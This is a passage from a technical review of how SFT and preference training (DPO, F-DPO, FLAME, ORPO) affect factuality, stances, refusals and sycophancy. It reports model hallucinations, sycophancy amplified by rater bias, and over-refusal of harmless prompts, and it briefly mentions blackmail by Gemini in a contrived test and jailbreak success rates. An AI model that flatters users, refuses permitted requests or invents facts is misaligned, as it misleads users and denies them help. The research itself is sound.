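Gekhman and colleagues left open whether DPO has the same problem with new facts. A contrast could help because it can make a false answer less likely as well as a true one more likely. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Katherine Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ways to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers without human labellers. A program scores the claims in each of a model's answers, either by checking them against reference texts or by measuring how confident the model is in them. The answer with the higher average score is preferred. The scoring is needed only during training.

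Preference pairs ranked by the model's own confidence can improve factual accuracy if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, since a claim that keeps changing from one sample to the next is more likely to be false. Training on these pairs teaches the model to leave out low-confidence claims, but it can't correct false claims the model makes with high confidence.

A model can also raise its average score by making fewer claims. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, while an answer with three true claims and no false ones scores 1.0. FActScore, the share of claims in a long answer that a reference source supports, has the same problem, so it includes a penalty for very short answers. Evaluations need to count both true and false claims to tell whether a model has become more accurate or just says less.

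In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to write short biographies of 500 people, then tested it on 183 other people and scored the results without a penalty for short answers. Llama-2 7B itself generated the training biographies, some from memory and others with access to retrieved documents.

| Model | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
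|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| The same, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieved biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieved biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieved biographies were far more accurate than those the model wrote, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them made the model less accurate. SFT on the model's own biographies also reduced its accuracy, though by less. This fits earlier findings that models don't improve by imitating their own answers.

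DPO gave both the best and the worst result among the fine-tuned models. When DPO used pairs of the model's own biographies ranked by FActScore, accuracy improved slightly. The model wrote about as many claims as before fine-tuning, but one more was true and about one fewer was false. When the retrieved biographies were preferred to the model's own, DPO increased the number of false claims by more than half and reduced the number of true ones.

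The most likely explanation is that the retrieved biographies differ from the model's own mainly in the facts they contain. Training on 500 biographies can't teach a model where 183 other people were born, but it can teach the model to include the kind of detail that retrieved documents provide, which it has to invent when it doesn't have the documents. SFT on the retrieved biographies teaches this habit more weakly. DPO exaggerates the habit because it trains on the difference between the two kinds of answers, much as DPO on answers with three and two bold headings produced an answer with 89 headings.

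### More true claims or fewer false ones

Lin and colleagues then applied these lessons to a general assistant based on Llama-2 70B. They divided the instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For factual instructions, they replaced the human-written SFT answers with the pretrained model's own answers. In the DPO stage, they added pairs in which one of the model's own answers was more accurate than the other. They discarded a pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, so that the remaining pairs differed mainly in accuracy.

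The table shows results on biographies, along with each model's win rate on AlpacaEval against the standard combination of SFT and DPO.

| Training | Win rate (%) | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The same, then DPO for following instructions | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| The same SFT, then DPO for accuracy only | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
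| The same SFT, then DPO for both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| SFT with the model's own factual answers | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| The same, then DPO for both (FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary DPO made the answers more helpful and longer, but it added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per biography, which made the biographies less reliable. DPO for accuracy alone made biographies more reliable by removing claims of both kinds, though more false ones than true. On a separate set of 241 factual instructions, it removed ten false claims per answer while the number of true claims rose slightly from 16.7 to 17.5, so making fewer claims can't explain the whole improvement.

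FLAME's biographies contained 1.3 more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones than those from standard SFT and DPO, with no loss in win rate. But FLAME's final DPO stage added 6.0 true claims and 9.0 false ones compared with its SFT stage. This made the biographies worse if a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, but much better if false claims do no harm. None of the fine-tuned models reached the FActScore of 53.1 that the pretrained model achieved when shown a few example biographies, mainly because the pretrained model wrote fewer claims.

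One pair of examples suggests that the FLAME model learned to shorten its answers when its knowledge is limited, which is a partial form of abstention. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, it gave a fairly short answer, while the standard DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors. Asked about Ji Sung, who is much better known, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

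### Correcting preference labels

Ordinary preference data can reward false answers, because judges may prefer an answer that sounds confident. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that says Australia's capital is Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city". A judge may prefer this to the one-word answer "Canberra", and training on that preference with DPO would make the false answer more likely.

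The F-DPO method first uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps their preference order, so "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer. If both answers have the same label, it keeps the original preference.

The method also changes the loss for pairs with a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one. Let $m$ be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, minus the change in the rejected answer's. The loss on a pair is

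$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,(h^- - h^+))\big)$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the labels of the preferred and rejected answers after swapping. If both labels are the same, this is DPO. Otherwise, the difference between the labels is one and the model has to exceed a margin of $\lambda$ before the loss treats the pair as correctly ranked.

Chaduvula and colleagues use a very large margin, $\lambda = 100$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight on a pair falls to 0.05 when $m$ reaches 30, but with the margin it is still above 0.99. The margin therefore nearly eliminates the decline in weight that limits how far DPO pushes a pair. This makes likelihood displacement a concern, and the wider gap between preferred and rejected answers that they report at larger values of $\lambda$ doesn't rule it out.

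The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. To get enough pairs with a factual and a hallucinated answer, the researchers had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. These pairs are near misses in Winston's sense, because the two answers differ in little besides a few facts.

Seven models answered prompts held out from the same data, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5, which counted as hallucinations.

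| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than DPO on all seven, and a lower rate than the starting model on all but the smallest Gemma. In most cases, the margin reduced hallucinations more than swapping the labels did. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced DPO's rate from 30.2 to 28.0 percent, the margin alone to 15.0 percent, and the two together to 8.4 percent. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone worked slightly better than combining the two.

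### How much depends on the judge

GPT-4o-mini both labelled F-DPO's training data and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by learning GPT-4o-mini's preferences. When labelling, GPT-4o-mini had to be extremely strict and count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, but when scoring, it had to be lenient and give credit for correct answers. The strict labels meant that F-DPO trained models to avoid vagueness and omissions as well as false statements.

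The judge sometimes scored answers as inaccurate because they were harmful. In one example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complies and scores 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy because its answer promotes illegal acts, while the F-DPO model refuses and scores 9. If the test prompts contained many such requests, part of the drop in the hallucination rate came from refusals.

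The results also depended on the prompts. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers before training. Ordinary DPO raised this to 2.0 percent and F-DPO to 3.0 percent. F-DPO had a lower rate than DPO for six of the seven models, but the differences were mostly small.

Some independent evidence supports the method. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and those of human raters on a sample of answers. On TruthfulQA, which has fixed correct answers, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right option 50.0 percent of the time before training, 47.2 percent after DPO and 58.5 percent after F-DPO. SFT on factually correct demonstrations lowered the score to 39.3 percent. As with Likra, these multiple-choice results show only that the model recognizes true answers better.

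Chaduvula and colleagues do not count true and false claims, so the source of the gains is harder to identify than in FLAME. They describe F-DPO's written answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise, which suggests that the gains came partly from saying less. But on the held-out prompts, the judge rated F-DPO's answers more helpful than the starting model's for all seven models, so the answers can't just have lost their content.

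### What the pair contrasts

DPO's effect on accuracy depends more on what each pair contrasts, and whether the model knows the facts in it, than on the use of pairs itself. In the FLAME pilot, DPO raised or lowered accuracy depending on how the researchers built the pairs. When both answers came from the model's memory and one was more accurate, DPO could teach the model to rely on facts it knew better. When one answer came from memory and the other drew on documents, DPO taught the model to write as if it had documents. In ordinary preference data, the answers may differ more in length and confidence than in accuracy, and DPO then makes the model's answers longer and more confident.

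Even a well-chosen pair gives a rough signal when answers are long. If the preferred biography contains eight true claims and two false ones, DPO raises the probability of all ten and lowers the probability of any true claims in the rejected biography. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each sentence separately and applies DPO only to the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. This is the same idea as reducing the penalty on correct steps in a wrong mathematical solution, and it depends just as heavily on accurate labels.

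It is less clear whether outside answers are harmful in themselves or only when they contain unfamiliar facts. The retrieved biographies in the FLAME pilot both came from a different process and contained facts the model didn't know. F-DPO also used answers from outside the models, but it reduced hallucinations on its own test prompts. One possible reason is that a corrupted answer shares most of the original's unfamiliar facts, so training makes those facts both more and less likely, and the two effects partly cancel. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the FLAME pilot with retrieved biographies that contain only facts the model already gives reliably. If DPO on those pairs no longer increased false claims, unfamiliar facts would be the cause.

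## Effects on values, refusals and flattery

A model's training examples influence whether it takes a side, stays neutral or declines to answer when a user asks a question that no reference text can settle, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. These examples also influence which requests the model refuses and how readily it tells users what they want to hear.

### Where a model's stances come from

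In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances at many points during fine-tuning. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and the death penalty, from prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 percent of them.

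The experiments applied SFT to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, using one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Neither is meant to teach political views, but on immigration, SFT on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by just 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

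The models were copying the stances in their data. When Bhatia and colleagues classified the training examples related to their topics, 72 percent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive. They then examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 percent resembled refusals. Much of the neutrality therefore came from GPT-3.5, which wrote those answers and often declined to take a position.

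### Ordinary preference pairs

The researchers then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH. They conclude that preference training "rarely realigns" the values that SFT set. The table shows how much the probabilities of support and opposition changed after training on UltraFeedback. Where the two changes don't cancel out, the probability of neutral answers also changed.

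| Topic | PPO, support / oppose | DPO, support / oppose | SimPO, support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Climate action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

"Rarely" is fair if it means that preference training did not turn supporters into opponents, but several of these shifts are not small. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. The SimPO shift is more than two-thirds of the largest shift the paper highlights for SFT, and well above the 0.15 from Alpaca.

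Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to the answer pairs. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take almost the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. DPO trains on the difference between the answers, so a stance they share largely cancels out.

This doesn't explain why neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. Perhaps the judges behind UltraFeedback preferred answers that engaged with the question. If the model had learned from WildChat to decline questions, preference training would then replace some of its refusals with answers, and on climate change those answers would mostly support action.

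### Pairs that take opposite sides

To find out whether the pairs or the training methods limited the shifts, the researchers built a dataset in which the paired answers took clearly different stances. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a value and once opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer as preferred. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

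| Topic | PPO, support / oppose preferred | DPO, support / oppose preferred | SimPO, support / oppose preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

DPO could therefore override what SFT had taught, in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and moves the model only part of the way towards others. Their Qwen3-4B results fit this, since DPO raised support for immigration by 0.56 and opposition by only 0.16. But the Llama result on abortion doesn't fit, because DPO raised opposition by 0.90 from a low starting point. Opposition must have started at 0.10 or lower, since a probability cannot exceed one.

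The differences between the three methods are less certain. DPO ran at a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of its lead. PPO also had a KL penalty, and weakening that penalty moved the model further. PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself, so it has little to reinforce when the model almost never takes the preferred side.

The paper's tables for models that began with SFT on Alpaca list identical shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on every topic, so at least one model's numbers must be wrong. The tables would otherwise be a useful check, because they show PPO moving some stances by more than 0.5.

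### Comforting words in place of help

Values also affect how a model treats a person in difficulty. Suppose a user has lost their job, is scared, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. A good answer can be kind, but it should also tell them to file for unemployment benefits today and to check their health insurance before cancelling it. A poor answer tells them to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends.

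*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this failure goal displacement. To detect it, a rater imagines deleting every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest is still a useful reply. The paper's benchmark has 230 invented requests for advice. In 65 of them, the user is distressed and also faces a hard constraint, such as a deadline or a rule, that a helpful answer must address.

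They tested three public versions of OLMo-2 7B, which come from the same pretraining run. The table shows the percentage of answers that failed.

| Type of request | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a constraint | 52.3 | 52.3 | 13.8 |
| A constraint only | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Distress only, the user wants comfort | 91.4 | 31.4 | 34.3 |

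In the last row, failure means giving advice that the user didn't want. SFT greatly reduced this, mainly because the pretrained model often didn't write a proper reply. DPO made no real difference. For users who were distressed and needed practical help, SFT changed nothing, and DPO cut failures from 34 requests to 9.

Two language models scored these answers, and their scores tend to agree only moderately with people's. Ariel and Laban therefore scored 25 answers from each version themselves. Their combined ratings gave six failures after pretraining, eight after SFT and one after DPO. The sample is tiny and deliberately includes many suspected failures, but it shows the same pattern as the models' scores.

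Comparing public checkpoints with the same architecture and pretraining can show which training stage changed a behaviour, but not which feature of that stage changed it. OLMo-2's DPO stage introduced new prompts, new answers and a new loss, and it added training on top of SFT. Failures on requests with neither distress nor a constraint also fell to zero, which suggests that DPO improved the answers in general. To isolate the effect of the contrast, researchers would need to continue SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO data.

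These results are compatible with those of Bhatia and colleagues. A judge comparing two replies to a worried user may well choose the one with concrete steps, so a model can learn to be practical from ordinary pairs even when it learns little from them about immigration.

### Harmful requests and merely alarming ones

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026) reproduced it by training three models with SFT on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked alarming.

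They explain this with the learning dynamics that Ren and Sutherland studied. Training on a refusal to prompt $x$ changes the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

In their measurements, $K$ was high between harmful and alarming prompts and stayed high throughout SFT.

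A simple calculation shows how a contrast can help. Suppose that one training step on refusing a harmful request raises its refusal score by 1 and that of an alarming request by 0.8. Adding a helpful answer to the alarming request lowers that request's refusal score by 1 and the harmful request's by 0.8. Together, the two examples raise the refusal score by 0.2 for the harmful request and lower it by the same amount for the alarming one. The model learns to treat the two requests differently, but only a fifth as fast as it would if they had nothing in common.

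Lu and colleagues reduced the similarity before teaching the model to refuse. They first trained the early and middle layers to represent 500 harmful prompts differently from 250 alarming ones, then ran ordinary SFT on refusals. The table compares this two-stage method with SFT alone and with SFT that also included the alarming prompts.

| Model | Training | Alarming prompts answered (%) | Safe on harmful prompts (%) |
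|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 72 | 72 |
| | SFT with alarming prompts | 69 | 77 |
| | Separation, then SFT | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34 | 95 |
| | SFT with alarming prompts | 53 | 95 |
| | Separation, then SFT | 71 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 59 | 93 |
| | SFT with alarming prompts | 59 | 91 |
| | Separation, then SFT | 85 | 91 |

The alarming prompts in the table come from OR-Bench, a test whose prompts were not used in training. After the separation stage, a judge preferred the two larger models' answers to those of the SFT-only models only about 46 percent of the time.

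This method contrasts prompts rather than answers, and the model still learns to refuse by imitation, so the results aren't direct evidence about DPO. They suggest, though, that a model needs to distinguish the two kinds of request before either kind of training can teach it to treat them differently.

Preference pairs can also mark the boundary between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The preferred answer is a refusal for the former and a helpful answer for the latter. One reason the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives for using DPO is that contrasts teach a model which categories of request warrant refusal. For the preferred answers, the developers tried human-written refusals and refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline. They chose the model's own, which should leave fewer differences of style between the two answers in a pair.

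### SFT and preference training compared on safety

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned three pretrained models with SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, or ORPO, which adds a contrast between preferred and rejected answers to the SFT loss. Lower is better for both numbers in the table. The first is the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of 250 alarming but harmless prompts that the model refused.

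| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO made all three models safer than plain SFT did, with less over-refusal, so its greater safety did not come simply from refusing more requests overall. But SFT with reasoning, which uses no rejected answers, caused the least over-refusal in Gemma and Qwen.

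SFT and ORPO were trained on different data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used 11,179 examples built from the safety prompts' original dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues do not mention including the ordinary prompts. ORPO's advantage could therefore come partly from more safety data.

Other results are less favourable to contrasts. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO raised the over-refusal rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 47.6 to 69.2 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO worked better on 5,406 filtered pairs than on a larger set of unfiltered pairs, so the choice of pairs mattered more than their number. That choice can even reverse the intended effect. DPO made models refuse less when the training pairs often contained two refusals.

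Geng and colleagues' best model declined most on jailbreaks, and they ran the same safety tests on models trained on their other pairs. Tülu-3-8B-SFT refused 96.2 percent of openly unsafe requests before DPO and between 95.6 and 96.5 percent afterwards, whichever pairs they used. Its resistance to jailbreaks started at 90.1 percent and fell with every set of pairs.

| Preferred / rejected answers | Jailbreak resistance of the two writers (%) | Student after DPO (%) |
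|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / 0.5B | 71.1 / 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B / 1B | 80.5 / 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many writers | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / 1.5B | 57.6 / 71.1 | 74.7 |

Geng and colleagues suspect that the preferred writer's weakness explains the damage from the last pair. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama pair the preferred writer was the more resistant of the two and the student still lost eight points. Their other suggestion, that the Tülu 3 prompts rarely bring out useful differences in safety, fits all four rows better. They did not run the same tests after SFT on the preferred answers, so it isn't clear whether imitation would have done more or less harm.

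Released chat models can't fill this gap. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of clearly harmful requests, but its developer has not disclosed the safety data, so outsiders can't trace the behaviour to a training method. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) used a better design to study a different question. It compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other fine-tuning data the same. Answering the question here would take a pair of models that differed only in whether they learned from the preferred answers alone or from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

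### How small biases become flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Preference training can cause it if the people or models that judge the answers favour agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens.

The ideal RLHF model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If answers that agree with a user's false belief earn $\delta$ more reward than answers that correct it, and rewards do not otherwise vary, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by

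$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. At the training optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e$, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 30 percent of the time would now do so 54 percent of the time. A bias too small to notice in any single comparison can thus have a large effect on the model, although real training usually stops before reaching this optimum.

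The effect also depends on the starting model. A model that agrees with a false belief once in a thousand answers would still do so fewer than three times in a thousand after training. When rewards vary, the exponential gives the highest ones the most weight, so a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the best of $N$ answers, a method with no negative gradient. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Selection changes the rate of agreement by

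$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where the covariance is positive if agreeing answers are especially common among the top scorers. If 30 percent of all answers agree with the user but half of the best ones do, SFT on the best answers teaches the model to agree about half the time. The bias enters through the judge's comparisons, and it reaches the model whether or not training pushes any answer down.

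### Do raters prefer flattery?

The evidence that human raters have this bias is mixed. The best-known evidence for it comes from Sharma and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters in Anthropic-HH were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The problem drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such failures to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

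Newer work by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether the agreement was justified in three preference datasets at Meta. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and rated how strongly each answer endorsed it. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

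| Dataset | Equally agreeable (%) | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 39.6 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic-HH concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters, who were ordinary users choosing the answer they liked, favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morality and relationships. The preference slightly reversed in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

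Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. They also warn that a model may learn to agree in general even from good data, because if most users' claims are valid, raters will often have good reasons to prefer agreement. The comparison is limited because nobody varied agreement while keeping the rest of the answer fixed, so the agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

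Developers can't detect a shared bias by checking whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about tired or stressed raters. If the same working conditions affect them all in the same way, their labels will be consistent but still biased.

Sycophancy can also come from pairs that no human has judged, as Blank and colleagues found with Olmo 3's two-model pairs.

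### Faults that imitation passes on

A model that imitates demonstrations also learns their authors' faults. SFT on WildChat taught models GPT-3.5's evasiveness, and SFT on Alpaca taught them to be supportive whatever the topic. No rater had to prefer these habits for the models to learn them. SFT also has no rejected answers, so it doesn't show the model which features of a demonstration its author would rather have left out.

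Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting the training answers that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. The paper describes three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after SFT alone and that other models lack: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

### How developers train character

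Developers use "character training" to mean training a model to show consistent traits, such as warmth, candour or caution. Published accounts differ on which training stage contributes most to these traits.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only versions behaved very similarly to the finished models on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that changes to SFT could have a large effect on Gemini's safety and behaviour, and they plan to try some. They do not extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

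The result agrees with *Value Drifts* and has a similar limitation. It shows that Gemini's later training left these traits mostly unchanged, but it doesn't show that contrasts can't change them. If the SFT answers came from earlier models that had gone through preference training, Gemini may have acquired the effects of the contrasts in that training by imitation.

*Index* argues for contrasts. It found that preference training helps most when people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't list everything that makes it better. Its example is open-ended writing, where no single reference answer is best. Character seems similar, since a reader can often recognize tact more easily than define it.

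Developers can also describe the traits in writing and have a language model score answers against the description. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that were likely to make a judge model reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. With randomly chosen values, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. Asking for empathy can therefore produce some flattery, but the effect was small even for values chosen to provoke it, and developers can rewrite the instructions that caused it.

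## Using both kinds of training together

Most published recipes run SFT before training on comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, gives the order as pretraining, SFT, preference training and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code. *WildTrace* (2026) also says that DPO typically follows SFT.

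### Why SFT usually comes first

A useful preference pair needs one better and one worse answer. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is good, two random samples contain one good and one bad answer with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, 2 percent of pairs do. If SFT raises $p$ to 0.3, 42 percent do. At $p = 0.99$, the share is back to 2 percent, and the model has little left to learn from such pairs.

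Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that SFT can make a model capable of new behaviour, while preference training on a fixed dataset mostly changes how often the model chooses among things it can already do. They distinguish between a model that never reaches a useful partial answer and one that reaches it but then gives the right next token too little probability. For example, a model may be able to finish a proof by induction but never start one. A few demonstrations can teach it to start, and comparisons between sound and faulty inductions can then improve the rest of the proof.

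The argument fails if the model can already write good answers. This can happen because developers now often include instructions and answers in the pretraining data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes adding about three billion tokens of such data near the end of pretraining. The argument also fails if the demonstrations are worse than the model's own answers, as they seem to have been when more SFT harmed Olmo 3.

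### Putting both into one loss

Instead of running the two kinds of training in sequence, developers can add their losses together. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss, which widens the gap between the two answers. As before, $\hat r_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the SFT loss on the preferred answer divided by its number of tokens $|y^+|$. This term counteracts likelihood displacement.

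The researchers had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones. They added each problem's human-written solution to the correct ones in case the model had found none. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after one round.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 |
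| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 |

Running SFT first did not change the results of training with the combined loss, and it did not fix the poor performance of plain DPO. SFT helped only as part of the loss during DPO training. The preferred solutions became more likely during training with the SFT term and less likely without it. A second round with newly sampled solutions raised accuracy to 78.0 percent, whereas doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8 percent. Accuracy reached 81.6 percent after four rounds.

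*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the SFT term as a constraint that keeps the average log-probability of the preferred answers above a floor while DPO widens the gap. Developers set this floor only indirectly, by choosing $\alpha$, so they can't tell in advance where it will be.

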